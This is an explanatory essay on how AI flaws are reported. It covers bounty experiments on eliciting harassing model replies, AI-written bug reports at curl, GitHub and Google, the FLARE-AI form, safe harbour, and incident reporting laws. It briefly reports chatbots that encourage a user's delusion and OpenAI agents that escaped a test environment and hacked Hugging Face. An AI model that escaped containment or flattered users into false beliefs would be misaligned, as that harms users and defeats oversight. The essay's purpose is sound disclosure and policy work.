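In both experiments, the people paid for novelty scored lower on harassment multiplied by novelty, the measure used to set their pay. The replies they obtained were less harassing and, on average, no more novel. Lower pay probably doesn't explain this, since the result was the same in both experiments. Walter suggests that participants struggled to pursue two goals at once.

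Participants paid for novelty did send the model more varied messages. When the researchers counted only replies above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's replies were also more varied. That comparison is weaker than the main one because it selects replies by their result, so the replies counted in each group may have come from different kinds of participant.

The better-performing half of participants obtained nearly all the valuable replies, whether or not they were paid for novelty. Walter concludes that an organiser should choose and train testers and set a minimum quality before rewarding originality. Most bounties already follow a cruder version of this rule, since they pay only for serious flaws and pay only the first person to report each one. Participants typically spent a little over half an hour on the experiment, so experts with several weeks might be better at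 combining quality with originality.

### Machine-written reports

Language models can also write bug reports, including convincing reports of bugs that don't exist. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. It opened its bounty in April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), a post on the blog of its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. By 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week. Its security team of seven could spend from hours to days assessing one, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). One machine-written report described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened.

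Stenberg first tried to discourage such reports without closing the bounty. According to LWN, curl asked people to say whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

A simple calculation shows why rewards attract bad reports when writing them becomes cheap. Sending a report is worthwhile if

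p × V > c

where p is the chance that the company accepts it, V is the reward and c is the cost of preparing it. If the reward is $5,000 and a report takes $200 worth of work, it pays to send only those with more than a 4% chance. If AI cuts the cost to $1, a chance above 0.02% is enough. The company still has to read all of them.

After curl removed the reward, the invented reports almost stopped. But by April 2026, the project was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Of these, 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of invented reports. Nearly all the reporters used AI. Better models may explain much of the improvement in quality, since developers of many other open-source projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

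Google's experience suggests that money matters as well. Its bounty for flaws in its open-source software still offered between $100 and $31,337 when, on 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting most reports until 2027. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google and curl were receiving very different reports at a time when people could use the same AI tools on both. Their software and rules also differ, so the reward may not be the only reason.

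GitHub, which hosts code for more than 180 million developers, kept paying but chose to favour people with a good record. It had already begun to require a working demonstration of each flaw and to send merchandise instead of money for minor findings, according to an earlier GitHub announcement. From 27 July 2026, it cut its public rewards by at least half at every level of severity, according to *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (The Hacker News, 2026). A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and $30,000 or more in a new programme for invited researchers.

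GitHub (2026) announced that researchers can qualify for an invitation with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers may send up to four reports while they establish a record. A bad report now has a downside in the calculation above, because it uses up one of the four. The limit could also prevent an inexperienced person from reporting a serious problem if they have already used their four reports on minor ones they misjudged.

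The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused its payments. HackerOne, the company that runs it, said that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used platform for web applications, lost its reward funding as a result but still accepts reports of flaws.

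### Triage time and real flaws

Checking bad reports costs far more than producing them. In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted an estimate by Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Engineers would need 1,780 hours to check them at half an hour each, which would cost about $128,000, or roughly 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast sells security products and may have chosen a striking example, but curl's team has also found that assessing a flaw usually takes longer than fixing it.

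Accurate reports can be an even heavier burden because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week, October 24* that curl was receiving about ten a day by late October. If each report took four hours, each member of a seven-person team would spend nearly six hours a day on them. The project had already closed to all vulnerability reports for July so that its developers could rest (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*), which meant that a real flaw found that month had to wait until August.

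AI tools have also led to many genuine repairs. In curl, they led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over 8 to 10 months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*. Bengio and colleagues write that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

The tools still rate severity poorly. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. In November, a scanning programme run by Anthropic sent curl 45 findings. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, November 14*, reports that within about a week the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest to be real bugs without security consequences. The scanner's success rate would be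 11% counting only vulnerabilities, but close to 100% counting all real bugs.

Some opponents of AI have urged curl to ignore these reports. Stenberg (2026) replies in *ignore the slop* that a vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. Attackers can run the same tools, so they may already know about the flaw described in an unread report. This argument is convincing for reports like those curl now receives, but weaker for a bounty like Google's, where reading mostly invalid reports leaves staff less time to fix known flaws.

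Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that volunteers can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions were below "high" severity. Public reporting may give attackers slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts this risk so that the project can keep up with reports. An AI company could not safely invite public reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons.

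Requiring a working demonstration filters out many invented reports, but AI can now write the demonstrations too, so companies will probably keep receiving more valid reports than they can handle. Google expects to pay out more in total in 2026 than in 2025, though some individual rewards may fall, according to SecurityWeek. Projects like curl already receive plenty of accurate reports without paying for them, so extra money would probably be better spent on paying people to check and fix flaws. Stenberg has asked the companies that depend on curl to fund more developers.

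## Reporting harms that are not security bugs

Anyone who finds a vulnerability in curl can report it to a team that knows how to fix it. It is harder to know where to report a chatbot that harms its users when no attacker is involved, especially if several companies' chatbots do the same thing.

Suppose Maya, a psychologist, treats a man who went to hospital after a chatbot agreed for weeks that his neighbours were sending him secret signals. She writes a script in which a user slowly develops the same belief, and runs it 50 times on each of four chatbots. Three of them encourage the belief in more than half of their conversations. Her patient's case is an incident, and her tests found a hazard in three products.

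Most paid programmes would reject Maya's report because her finding involves no attacker. She has to find someone else who accepts such reports. She also doesn't know whether any company would have to act on her report, or whether it could ban her for running the tests.

### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Security organisations include the CERT Coordination Center, which helps software makers deal with shared vulnerabilities, and MITRE, whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm. Here are seven of the 12 systems, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026:

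| Reporting system | Whose AI it covers | What it accepts | Fields in the form | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd form | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, HackerOne form | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | Yes |
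| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | Incidents | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 19 | Yes |

The three that allow anonymous reports are the only ones among the 12. Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

1. People don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew of the security organisations.
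2. Each system accepts different things and sorts them into different categories, so a reporter must study the rules of each one.
3. The forms ask for too much or too little. To investigate a reply, a developer needs to know the model, its version, whether the person used an app or another company's product, and sometimes the country. Most forms ask only for the model.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
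5. Few systems warn reporters about evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated.

Maya would have to send her results to three companies separately. Someone who wanted to notify a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

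### Maya's report in FLARE-AI

To address these problems, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source online form that can send one report to many recipients. In the summer of 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The form therefore has six required fields but can expand to about 30, depending on the answers.

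It begins with three yes-or-no questions. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and goes no further. The other two answers determine the type of report:

| | Someone could exploit the flaw | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has already occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

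Maya could report her patient's case as a real-world incident, with his consent, and her test results as a hazard. In the hazard report, she would select the three chatbots and describe her script, their replies and what they should have said. The form would show her which company policies the replies may have breached.

She then marks the harm as psychological and rates its severity twice, once for an individual and once for society. Academic researchers had pointed out that a flaw such as sycophancy can seem minor in one person's conversations but be serious across a population.

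At the end, Maya can download the report as a file that other organisations' software can read, and FLARE-AI doesn't have to keep a copy. FLARE-AI suggests recipients, and she chooses the three developers and the AI Incident Database.

In practice, she would probably have to send most of the copies herself, because FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations when it opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre gave no figures for its use. During the consultation, security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped to remove confusing wording. Future research is needed to find out whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

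One working way to report these harms is through FLARE-AI, whose reports go to the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that experts at the center review each report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also add the flaw to the public CVE list. But the center's form accepts only vulnerabilities, so its staff may decide that a chatbot's agreement with a delusion is outside their remit.

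### The 2025 proposals

FLARE-AI puts into practice part of a plan by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The 34 authors, who include lawyers, security specialists and AI researchers, make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard report and follow agreed rules of engagement.
- Developers should accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules.
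- The field should build shared infrastructure to notify every developer that a flaw affects, because many jailbreaks and other flaws work on more than one company's model.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes extending coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a coordinator alerts every company that a software flaw affects, and the details stay private until the companies have fixes.

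It would need some changes to work for Maya's finding, because the flaw may never be fully fixed. After more training, one chatbot might still encourage the delusion in 20% of conversations and another in 45%. A coordinator could instead agree on a test with all three companies, give them 90 days to improve, and then publish each one's score. The companies would know the test in advance, so the coordinator should write a new script for the final round.

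### Legal risks for testers

Maya pretended to be someone with a delusion and ran hundreds of automated conversations, either of which might breach a chatbot's terms of service. The most likely penalty is a ban, though the company could, in principle, also sue her for breach of contract.

Criminal charges are much less likely. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access only if they enter areas of a computer that are off-limits to them. Typing misleading messages into one's own account probably doesn't qualify. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a study of delusions may not count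 as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

Another uncertainty is whether a jailbreak violates US copyright law, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar one for research on bias and other harmful output from generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change.

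A company's promise of safe harbour can therefore help researchers more than an exemption. Many bounties already promise it to people who look for security flaws, and in 2024 OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft proposal for such protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published standard safe harbour terms for AI research that its customers can adopt.

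Each promise covers only the systems of the company that makes it, so Maya would need one from all four developers. She should also check whether each promise protects her account as well as shielding her from lawsuits, because she can't finish the study if a developer bans her from its chatbot.

### Why companies set limits

Companies worry that safe harbour would protect abusers. Someone banned for using a chatbot to write scams could claim to have been testing its safeguards. A company can reduce this risk by asking testers to register their plans in advance, use only their own accounts and report what they find by a set date. Registration would be awkward for people who discover a problem by accident, but they are unlikely to have run hundreds of suspicious conversations.

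The time needed to check reports is a stronger objection, as curl's experience shows. Maya's results from the three chatbots consist of 150 long conversations, which would take an employee 25 hours to read at ten minutes each. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that people might also submit many slight variations of the same prompt, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. For Maya's report, staff could read 20 conversations chosen at random and run her script themselves.

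Companies also have reason to fear the publication of flaws they can't fix. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of reports would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI lets people keep their reports on their own computers. Secrecy makes sense for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons. It is much less useful in Maya's case, because a chatbot can encourage a delusion without anyone attacking it, and doctors and families could use the information immediately to protect people.

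A company may also keep a detailed report secret to protect itself, since the report would prove in a later lawsuit that the company knew about the problem.

### Duties to report serious incidents

No law requires a company to act on every outside report, but some laws require companies to report serious incidents to governments. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had such requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since adopted their own.

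The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

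The duty will start on the same delayed dates as the other requirements for high-risk systems, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The 2026 amendments delay it indirectly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they postpone the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has practically nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

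General chatbots usually fall outside Article 73, but Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Fischer and Presta describe the main US laws, all of which apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones:

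| Law | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread breaches of EU law or infrastructure failures | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
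| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The state laws cover only "critical safety incidents". In California, these include injuries from loss of control over a model, and certain disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

Even a serious failure can fall below the threshold for reporting. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation.

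Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required that report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did, but that the requirement may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta think the law's definition of a reportable incident arguably excludes the attack, because it caused no death, injury or other listed harm. GovAI recommends that governments also require reports of near misses, and that they try a safe harbour for companies that report early and candidly.

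The state laws also leave out smaller companies. A companion app might run on a freely downloadable model that no frontier developer monitors. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the spread of open models and AI agents makes independent incident reporting urgent.

### Whether gradual psychological harm counts

In the EU, an illness like that of Maya's patient could count as serious harm to health. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), such harm includes conditions that require hospital treatment and psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities, such as day-to-day functioning. Someone who had stopped seeing friends but still worked and looked after themselves would probably not meet this standard. The guidance is written for high-risk systems, but Article 55 uses the same definition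 of a serious incident, so the AI Office might interpret that definition similarly for chatbots.

It is less clear whether weeks of agreeable replies are an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. If a company designed its chatbot to be warm and supportive, the chatbot may have worked as planned. Maya could argue that encouraging a delusion breaks the company's rules, which would make it a malfunction.

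Cause is the hardest part to establish. Under the draft, a system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes count too, such as when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan. But the draft excludes harm from uses that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

Suppose that 300 heavy users of a chatbot develop psychosis in a year, and that 200 of them would have done so without it. The relative risk, R, is 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the probability that the chatbot caused any one of them is:

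1 − 1 ÷ R = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

If a chatbot caused 100 of 300 cases of psychosis among its users, the chance that it caused any given case would be one in three. That chance would exceed 50% only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk of psychosis. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report when a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and a regulator might decide that one chance in three is enough. Otherwise, the company would have no duty to report any of the cases, even though together they would be a public health problem.

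A duty to report trends would suit this kind of harm better. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has a similar requirement. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures will not show whether a chatbot made anyone ill, and a company that detects more crises will report higher numbers than one that overlooks them.

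The deadlines also depend on the company knowing about a case. A report from Maya could trigger a deadline, which makes it more useful than a complaint on social media that nobody at the company reads. This dependence may also give a company a reason not to look too hard for cases itself.

### What incident databases count

A case that no company has to report may still reach a public database. The AI Incident Database gives each event a number and links to news stories about it. By September 2026, the numbers had reached at least 1,697. The database covers more than chatbots. Entry 1,697, for example, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The AI Vulnerability Database takes cases from users. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards to help governments make policy.

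These databases are useful for finding similar cases. If Maya finds five other entries about chatbots and imagined messages from neighbours, she has a pattern to investigate and perhaps other doctors to call. But the number of entries can't show how common a harm is, because it depends on three things:

entries = N × h × s

A database gains N × h × s entries, where N is the number of users, h is the share who come to harm, and s is the share of harmed people whose cases reach the database. Suppose that in one year a chatbot has 100 million users and harms one in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people. If 2% of those cases make the news and enter the database, it gains 20 entries. The next year, the chatbot has 300 million users, but a safer model harms one in 200,000, or 1,500 people. Journalists have become interested, so 4% of cases make the news, and the database gains 60 entries. The number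 of new entries has tripled although the risk to each user has halved.

Gradual harms are likely to have a very low chance of being reported. A death that leads to a lawsuit may appear in newspapers around the world, but few journalists would write about someone who slowly lost touch with friends. Reports also differ in how many people they cover, since one entry can describe a single patient or a fault that affected thousands.

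A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would create a national database of AI flaws. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would run a voluntary programme to collect reports of flaws and develop common definitions for them. These definitions would make entries easier to compare, but the totals still wouldn't show how often flaws occur. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
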